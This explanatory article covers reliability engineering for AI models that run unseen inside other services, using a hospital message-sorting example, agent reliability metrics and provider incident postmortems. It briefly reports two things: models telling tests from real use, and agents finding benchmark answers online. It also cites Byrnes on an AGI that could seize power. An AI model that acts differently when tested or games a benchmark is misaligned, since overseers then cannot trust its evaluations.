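# Reliability engineering for AI models that run as background infrastructure

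## What changes when a model becomes background infrastructure

Reliability engineering aims to make systems work correctly for as long as people need them, and to limit the harm when they fail. Engineers have applied it to telephone networks, aircraft and computers for decades. More recently, it has become relevant to AI models because many of them now run inside other services. Software sends the model a request and other software acts on the answer, without a person looking at the exchange. These models route messages, flag suspicious payments and check changes to computer code. The people affected never consult the model and often do not know it is there.

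A *background model* is a model that other software calls automatically and whose individual outputs people don't normally read. A *foreground model* is one that a person consults, as when someone asks a chatbot a question, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. The terms describe how a model is used, so the same model can be both at once.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a pilot at Stanford Medicine that used one model in the background and another whose output clinicians saw. When a patient's message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the records company Epic chose to keep costs down, put it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined which instructions went to GPT-4, which drafted a reply. The clinician saw the draft next to the patient's message and could use it or write a reply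 from scratch. Clinicians could therefore see a poor draft, but could notice a wrong category only if it made the draft odd.

### The reader as a safeguard

Someone who reads a model's answer checks it without meaning to. A reader who notices that the answer is about the wrong drug, or contradicts something they already know, asks again or ignores it. Some readers also complain, which is how developers learn of many defects. This check is unreliable, because readers get tired and wrong answers can look plausible, but it takes no extra work and covers mistakes that no one foresaw.

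A program that receives a model's answer checks only what its programmer thought to check. If it checks only that the label is "urgent", "same day" or "routine", it will reject any other label but accept "routine" for a patient with chest pain.

A hypothetical hospital group receives 10,000 written messages a day from its patients. A model gives each message one of three labels, and queue software sorts the messages on clinicians' screens by label. Clinicians never use the model directly. They eventually read the messages, but in the order the labels determine, so an urgent message labeled "routine" waits behind several thousand others.

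The example is invented, but it resembles a real system at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has several million members. *Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work* records that patients' messages there once went straight to physicians' inboxes. In May 2022 the health system began passing them through language-processing algorithms first. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) counted 4.7 million messages over five months of 2023, or about 31,000 a day. The algorithms marked 7.6% of them as "emergent", for faster review, and regional staff resolved nearly a third of all messages before they reached a physician's inbox. The algorithms were older and smaller than large language models, and were trained on about 20,000 messages that nurses had annotated. The study reports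 on labels and workload, but not on missed emergencies.

More recently, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models miss emergencies, using 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each message and found that 165 described a hazard. The prompt told the models to err on the side of escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49 of the 165, GPT-5.5 flagged 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 3. The researchers had decided that a system should sort messages without a physician only if it caught at least 80% of the hazards and left at least 80% of the harmless messages alone. None of the models, older classifiers or combinations they tried met that standard. These figures apply only to those model versions and that prompt, and later models may do better.

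Two set-ups did meet a looser target, which assumes that clinicians review whatever the software flags. One caught 85.5% of the hazards and the other 93.9%, but they flagged 729 and 878 of every 1,000 messages respectively, so clinicians would still read most of them. The unflagged messages were not especially safe either. In the first set-up, 12 of the 271 unflagged messages per 1,000 were hazards, about 4.4%, against 8.2% of all messages. On this evidence, catching hazards still depended mostly on clinicians reading the messages, so a hospital group that removes those readers to save labour needs a much better sorter than any in the study.

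### Fault, error and failure

Engineers have exact words for the ways in which a system goes wrong. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that apply to anything from a logic gate to a network with human operators. A system delivers *correct service* when what it delivers implements its function, meaning what the system is for. The other terms follow from that:

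- A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

Suppose the hospital group's prompt contains a fault, the line "requests for repeat prescriptions are routine". The fault lies dormant for months while patients ask for hay fever tablets. Then a patient with diabetes writes that her insulin ran out two days ago, that she has been vomiting, and that she would like a refill. Her message activates the fault, and the database now holds an error, the label "routine". If she waits until the next afternoon for an answer, the hospital group's service has failed. If a nurse sees the message on arrival and moves it up the queue, the error does not lead to a failure.

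How the wrong label is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the queue software alone, the label is a failure of the model and an external fault for the queue software. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation in the same way, with one component's failure becoming a fault for whatever receives its service.

Whether an error turns into a failure depends partly on redundancy, which means having a second way to do or check the same thing. Designers add some redundancy on purpose, but some is unintentional, and Avižienis and colleagues think it is hard, if not impossible, to build a system without any redundancy. A person who reads a foreground model's output is unintentional redundancy. No design document lists the reader as a component, so when a company moves from a chat window to automatic calls, nothing in the plans prompts anyone to replace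 the reader.

The taxonomy also judges failure by the system's function, not its written specification. A sorter can follow its prompt exactly and still fail because the prompt was wrong. Under the taxonomy, failures can also be disputable, and urgency is an example. Even the three physicians in the Medicaid study did not always agree on what was a hazard. Their agreement score was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

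*Reliability*, in the taxonomy, is "continuity of correct service". Engineers measure it as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. *Availability* is "readiness for correct service", but operators of online services usually use the word for something weaker, the share of time in which the service answers at all, whether or not the answers are right. The weaker sense is more useful for background models because it separates whether an answer arrives from whether it is correct. A sorter that is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month has an availability of 99.9%, even if it also labels every message from one clinic "routine" for three days of that month.

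Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing. For AI models, the term is more useful for a service that keeps giving wrong answers without raising an alarm. In their 2004 taxonomy, this would be an unsignaled content failure.

### What makes a model infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that something becomes infrastructure only in practice, for people engaged in particular activities. The message sorter is infrastructure for the nurses who work through its queue, but the software team that maintains it treats it as a product, with bugs to fix and invoices to process.

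"Infrastructure" ordinarily implies that many people or services depend on something, that they stop noticing it while it works, and that removing it is expensive. The expense builds up gradually. Two years after the sorter arrives, the hospital group has moved the staff who used to open the post and written its shift patterns around the queue, so switching the sorter off would mean finding those staff again.

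*Now You See It* (2021) challenges the idea that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks by questioning how much a breakdown reveals. It also contrasts the view that technology works because of its original design with the view that people keep it working through constant maintenance and repair. Its subject is infrastructure in general, but both points also apply to background models. Nurses will phone within minutes if a message sorter stops, but the sorter will look the same as it did the day before if it starts mislabeling one message in fifty. People also keep changing these systems. Kaiser Permanente's team, for instance, updated its pipeline on a regular schedule. Avižienis and colleagues count such maintenance as a form of development, so each update can introduce new faults.

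They also define trust as accepted dependence. The hospital group's managers have accepted their dependence on the model, but patients who do not know about the model depend on it without having accepted that dependence.

### The layers beneath one call

When the hospital group's software asks for a label, the request passes through several layers, usually in the hands of different companies.

| Layer | What it does | A possible fault in the hospital example |
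|---|---|---|
| Application | Combines the prompt with the patient's message and acts on the answer | An edit to the prompt drops the rule on chest pain |
| Gateway | Forwards the request to one of several model providers | A new setting sends requests to a cheaper model |
| Model | Turns the text into a label | Training left it weak on slang |
| Serving software | Loads the model onto chips and shares them among many requests | A bug garbles some outputs under heavy load |
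| Cloud | Rents out machines, storage and network connections | An expired certificate blocks traffic |
| Data centre | Houses, powers and cools the machines | A power fault stops the chips |

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the application layer as a combination of a prompt in ordinary language, a set of tools that the model may call, and a loop that alternates between the two. Much of the program's logic is therefore written in English, which the usual software tests do not cover.

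Slang is a real concern for a model that sorts messages. In the study by Basu and colleagues, 59% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, against 20% of the scenarios that physicians had scripted. A hospital group that tests its message-sorting model on invented messages will be testing it on language that differs from what people actually write.

Gateways save a customer from writing separate code for each provider, and some are very large. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens (chunks of text, often a short word or part of one) that passed through a single gateway, OpenRouter. An intermediary can also obscure which model a customer is using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to supply a well-known company's model. Of 92 research projects that called models over the internet, 21 used at least one such service, with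 code that still named the official model. This is a small sample of academic software, and hospitals buy more carefully, but researchers also have a professional reason to know which model they are using.

Customers cannot see the arrangements lower down the supply chain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, an article on the overlapping outages of September 2026, reports that Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of one SpaceX data centre and also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft. A hospital group that uses a Claude model through a gateway may have no contract with any of these companies.

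### How far such use has spread

Direct counts of background models are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from traffic over APIs (application programming interfaces), which let software use a model without a chat window. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI*, the company's APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, they would process the whole OpenRouter sample in under five days. The heise article *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* cites a figure of more than 9,000 companies that had each processed over ten billion tokens.

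Token counts do not show whether anyone read the output. Anthropic's data come closer, because the company classifies samples of its traffic by how people and software use the model. In January 2026 it found that automated use still dominated its API traffic, while just over half of the conversations in its chat product were collaborative. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) gives examples of work that needs less human involvement, such as billing support, sales outreach and market monitoring, but it also records a sharp fall in the automated share of API traffic. Much API traffic also comes from coding tools, whose users often look at the result. API traffic therefore overstates background use, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can work out.

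Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, further blur the line between interactive and background use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat conversation to produce a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session for the same task in the coding tool Claude Code contained one human prompt. Someone presumably reads the finished post, but most users no longer read the intermediate steps.

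According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. The report describes this concentration as a source of single points of failure, since a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Developers and regulators struggle to see all the uses a model supports, and repairs after deployment are difficult because they disrupt the services built on it.

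An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues, by contrast, that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. It reports that in about 50 applications that predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal or insurance risk, most organisations were still using simple statistical methods that are decades old. It also reports that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The continued use of older methods is a good reason not to assume that the newest models already run everything. The figures on working hours are less relevant to background models, because hours of personal use exclude the calls that software makes by itself.

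Older models can also cause harm. The essay's example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after someone suspects an infection. In the taxonomy's terms, that input was a development fault, and it did not show until the tool was in use.

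### The alignment question

An *alignment property* is a feature of how a model behaves relative to what its developers and users intend, such as honesty about its own failures. Developers have shaped many of these properties with a reader in mind. A courteous tone and a clear explanation are useful in a chat window but irrelevant when the output is a one-word label. The message sorter needs to label the same message consistently, return "cannot tell" instead of guessing, and disregard instructions pasted into a patient's message. The question is which properties matter once nobody reads the outputs, and how far engineering around the model can make up for the ones it lacks.

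Testing before launch is only a partial safeguard, and it may be the last time anyone reads a background model's outputs one by one. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A sorter that behaved well only when tested would pass the hospital group's trial, and the clinicians' routine work would then give them no chance to discover the problem.

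## Reliability as something different from capability

Capability is what a model can do. Developers usually measure it as accuracy, the share of test tasks the model gets right, but accuracy doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Two message sorters could each label 95% of messages correctly and fail in different ways. One always mislabels messages about a certain class of drugs, so once the hospital group finds the pattern, it can send those messages straight to a nurse. The other has a one-in-twenty chance of mislabeling any message and may label the same message differently an hour later, so a month of testing would not reveal which messages to keep away from it.

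Consistency affects whether an operator can find the failures and work around them, and whether two patients who write the same thing get the same treatment. It is no substitute for accuracy, since both sorters produce the same number of wrong labels a day.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for measuring such differences in AI agents. The metrics are based on four concerns that recurred under different names in a survey of safety-critical fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

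| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
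| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

"Safety" here covers only the harm an agent does while failing at a legitimate task. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks and the question of whether an agent has the right goals. They acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its users never wanted.

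### Three of the metrics in numbers

To measure outcome consistency, researchers run each of T tasks several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. They then average over the tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Two agents can both have 50% accuracy but score 0 and 1. The first succeeds on 5 of 10 runs of every task, so each p is 0.5 and each term is (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so each p is either 1 or 0 and each term is 1.

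An early draft of the study used a faulty version of this formula. The faulty version gave a score of 0 to every task whose outcome varied at all, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains. An agent that succeeded on 9 of 10 runs of every task would have scored 0, but the corrected formula gives it 0.64.

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so the metric is most informative for agents of middling accuracy. An inaccurate agent can also score as high as an accurate one. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the study's two sets of tasks,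 the least accurate agent got 12.9% right and the most accurate got 79.2%, but both scored 0.84.

Fault robustness compares accuracy when tools misbehave with accuracy when they work:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

The researchers injected faults into a fifth of the agents' tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. Each agent's score is its accuracy with the faults divided by its accuracy without them. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, as does one that falls from 40% to 36%, so the ratio means little unless the accuracy is reported with it.

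*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers group tasks with similar ratings into bins:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

Suppose the message sorter assigns 1,000 labels, 800 of them with 95% confidence and 200 with 80% confidence. In the first group, 760 labels are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. In the second, only 100 are right, so the gap is 0.30. The score is 1 − (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.94, which looks excellent even though half the labels in the smaller group are wrong.

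A well-calibrated model may still be useless for sorting good answers from bad. A sorter that reports 95% confidence for every message and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which messages a nurse should check. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A hospital group that wants to pass doubtful messages to people needs discrimination more than calibration.

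### Reliability against accuracy over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5.
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash.
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. The team ran each agent on every task five times, and also tested it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero on models that supported this. The outcomes still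 varied because of effects such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not guarantee that a background model will behave the same way each time.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. In the tracker, accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

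Part of that contrast comes from the scale. An agent that fails consistently scores high on consistency, and one that fails equally often with and without faults gets a full score for fault robustness. Even the weakest agent therefore started at 0.69, which left less room for improvement. Comparisons between successive models are more convincing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than the models they replaced, but no more reliable on GAIA. Consistency also varies considerably with the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

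Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Most agents handled tool faults well, yet several lost accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. This is a problem for a message sorter, whose input is whatever patients type. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common remaining violation was wrong charges or refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would remove the problem, because a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks. Their evidence covers only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and one way of connecting each model to its tools. The team also discovered that some agents had been finding GAIA's answers online, and had to block those routes before measuring again.

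### Newer models

Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, and researchers have mostly tested them with two simpler measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on c of n runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

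pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

A model that succeeds on five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those runs include at least one success. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied these measures to 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their estimated chance of getting a whole family right, with four runs of each variant, averaged 85.8%. If every run had an independent 3% chance of failing, that figure would be about 61%, so the failures must cluster on particular prompts. These prompts are harder for models than everyday ones, because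 the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. Most of the wrong answers, 73%, also involved visual perception, which a text sorter does not need.

The gaps are often wider on longer tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, but it completed only 47.5% of the workflows on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

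Choosing a model by its accuracy can therefore mean choosing the less reliable one. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash 28%, but Gemini was more likely to pass eight times in a row, at 18% against 13%. Claude Opus 5.5 beat both, with 69% on one attempt and 44% on all eight. On the coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), however, Astra was more consistent than Opus. Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus for 9, although Opus got full marks at least once on more tasks, 47 against 36. Consistency seems to depend on both the model and the kind of work, so a hospital group cannot infer it from a general ranking.

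Newer models have not closed the gap everywhere. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on office work. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, succeeded on all three runs for between 47% and 50% of tasks. That was about twice Opus 5.5's 24%, but roughly 20 points below Astra's single-run score.

On some work, however, the strongest models succeed almost as reliably over repeated runs as in a single run. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on long chains of calls to other software, which resemble what many background models do. The leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs than in a single run, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. This conflicts with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since the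 smaller models in their study often failed consistently, whereas every model could complete nearly every task in *APIFlow-Bench*.

A stable total score can also hide changes in which tasks a model passes. In two successive rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which simulates customer-records work, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks each time, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and another 15 went from fail to pass.

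### Claims that expire

None of these scores measures reliability in the classical sense, which requires a stated period and stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues offer their metrics as a working substitute. They argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as failure for an agent, what range of requests it will receive, or what the limits of its operating conditions are.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) stays closer to the classical definition. It requires a reliability claim to have a definition of failure, an *operating envelope* (the conditions under which the claim holds) and evidence. The hospital group might define failure as the model labelling a message "routine" when it describes a hazard. The envelope might be messages in English from adult patients, handled by one version of the model with one version of the prompt. The evidence would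 come from tests before launch and records afterwards.

That evidence is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same. Whenever someone changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, Pan and colleagues want the operator to document the change and retest whatever it affects. They count each update that a self-improving system makes to itself as a new version, which the operator must document and retest in the same way.

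Retesting can be expensive. To claim with 95% confidence that the sorter misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000, the hospital group would need to test it on about 3,000 independent hazard messages without a miss. If hazards make up about 8% of messages, as in the Medicaid study by Basu and colleagues, physicians would have to read more than 36,000 messages to find that many. They might have to start again when the model is updated. An operator would probably reuse the labeled messages, but those gradually become less like what patients currently write.

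Pan and colleagues also insist on accounting for *exposure*, which is how much work a system did while its failures were being counted. In their example, companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58. But Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083.

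To find out whether each company was improving, they modeled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets a company's starting rate and β its trend. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2%, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as the simplest random model allows. Once Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error accordingly, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from zero, and concluded that the honest course was to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

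The same method would suit the message sorter, with the number of messages as the exposure. Counting failures would be harder, because a wrong label leaves no record like those in the car data, where an event appears only when someone or something ends autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues warn that even the car count misses hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over.

Their framework counts a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning, and counts abstaining or asking for human review as a success when the model lacks support for a conclusion. Rewarding abstention makes sense for a message sorter, provided that someone handles the messages it leaves undecided. Judging the reasoning fits background models less well, because in Avižienis and colleagues' terms a correct label is correct service, however the model arrived at it. It is better to treat unsound reasoning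 as a warning that the next label may be wrong.

### Whether the engineering fits AI at all

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that these methods can work for the most powerful future systems. He wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt other engineers' practices and write detailed specifications. Byrnes had worked at a company that built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that entered the sun's corona.

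In his account, their methods rest on three kinds of knowledge. Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters. They know the environment in detail, including temperatures, vibrations and possible attackers. They have a working theory of the device, which lets them calculate its performance from the properties of its parts. They then test the device and compare the measurements with the theory, and a mismatch exposes something they had overlooked.

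Byrnes argues that all of this is missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could found and run an innovative company alone. He says nobody could write the specification, because such a system is valuable for doing things nobody has thought of. He still thinks something equally rigorous is necessary. Like the solar probe, an AGI that could seize power would have to work the first time, and he does not know how anyone could achieve that.

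One objection is that a specification need only list what the system must not do. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter. If it followed the spirit of the list instead, he argues, a long list would add nothing to "don't do bad things". Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. He replies that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of such systems act freely.

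Several commenters defended a more modest use of the methods. One pointed out that AI companies already write large specifications for their current models. Another proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate in a single call. Byrnes agreed that this might be possible, but compared it to engineering a car for a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, meaning doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness when the situation changes, and thinks language models are much better at reliability.

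At 10,000 messages a day, even 99.99% accuracy means one wrong label a day on average, and if errors are independent, only about 37% of days pass without any. A commenter with experience of large cloud systems added that beyond roughly 99.9%, each further step is far more expensive than the last, slows development more, and means giving up more features. Someone else suggested using many imperfect copies that check one another, though that helps only if they do not all fail together.

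In Nancy Leveson's approach to system safety, engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, instead of every correct action. The hospital group could also decide that no message may wait unread for more than four hours, whatever its label, and have the queue software enforce the limit. The rule would hold even if nobody understood how the model chooses its labels.

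Byrnes was writing about AGI, and a background model with a narrow job comes closer to meeting his conditions. The hospital group can say fairly well what its sorter should do, even if physicians disagree about some messages. It can also describe the sorter's environment by sampling the messages it receives. But it lacks the working theory, so evidence about the sorter easily goes out of date. A bridge engineer can calculate how a design will bear an untried load, but the hospital group cannot calculate how its sorter will label messages about a disease that appeared last month, and its old test results do not cover them.

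## Silent failure: wrong answers from a service that looks healthy

A model that passed its tests can get worse later, and how hard that is to notice depends on how the service fails. A request to the hospital group's message sorter can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the queue software receives | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error code, or nothing | Counting errors |
| Late answer | A label after the time limit | A timer |
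| Malformed answer | Text that is not one of the three labels | A format check |
| Plausible wrong answer | "Routine" for a patient with chest pain | Knowing the right label |

Ordinary monitoring counts errors, measures response times and checks formats. These checks are easy to automate because they don't depend on what the message means. A plausible wrong answer passes all of them because it arrives on time, with a success code and in the right format. Detecting it requires knowing the right answer, and the hospital group would not need the model if it already had the right answer for every message.

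Companies can repair obvious failures quickly, but the silent faults of summer 2025 lasted for weeks. When one version of Claude began returning errors on January 10, 2026, Anthropic posted its first notice at 14:33 UTC, had identified the problem by 15:00 and declared it resolved at 15:41, according to its *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026).

Providers' status pages are little help with silent faults. The page that carried OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gives aggregate availability across all models and error types. The first notice listed three affected parts of the API but did not specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

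### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Sam McAllister, Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

| Bug | Models and dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests on Anthropic's own service | Bedrock | Vertex AI |
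|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Some requests | None | None |
| Token-selection bug | From August 25 or 26; Haiku 3.5 until September 4, Opus 3 until September 12, possibly Sonnet 4 | Some requests | None | None |

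The routing error sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sharply increased the number of misrouted requests. The worst hour came two days later. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. According to a timeline on FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, the repair ended on September 16 on Vertex AI and September 18 on Bedrock.

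The output corruption came from misconfigured TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and syntax errors in code.

The token-selection bug had a longer history. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that the software sometimes dropped a token it should have kept, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The failure depended on factors such as how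 many requests the chip was handling together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the compiler bug was a dormant fault, which the workaround had kept from causing errors for eight months.

Suppose the sorter had been running on Sonnet 4 in mid-August with 95% accuracy, and that misrouting lowered its accuracy on the affected messages by 20 percentage points (an invented figure). Of 10,000 messages a day, 80 would have gone to a wrong server, and the sorter would have made 16 more mistakes than its usual 500. Chance alone moves the daily number of mistakes by about 22 in either direction, so even a manager with a perfect count of wrong labels would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

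A format check in the queue software would reject a Thai character, because it is not one of the three labels. But if the token-selection bug dropped "urgent" and left "same day" as the most likely label, the software would accept the wrong label.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it released changes to a small share of its servers first. None of these checks revealed the decline users were reporting. McAllister says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so its score on a whole task may not change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Complaints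 jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company had no clear way to connect them with recent changes.

Users exposed the bugs, and Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping the company identify and isolate them. Anthropic fixed the routing thirty days after the first requests were misrouted.

Anthropic then promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code against known results. His criticism fits the token-selection bug well, because a test can compute the most likely tokens exactly and compare them with the code's output. It fits the routing error less well,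 because each server may have worked as designed but received the wrong requests.

### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

- **March 4:** Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the tool seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers. It reversed the change on April 7, after users said they preferred the better answers.
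- **March 26:** Engineers meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. They fixed this on April 10.
- **April 16:** A new line in the prompt told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

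The March 26 bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own staff, who use the tool daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers tried to reproduce it. Anthropic again credited users, some of whom had posted specific, reproducible examples.

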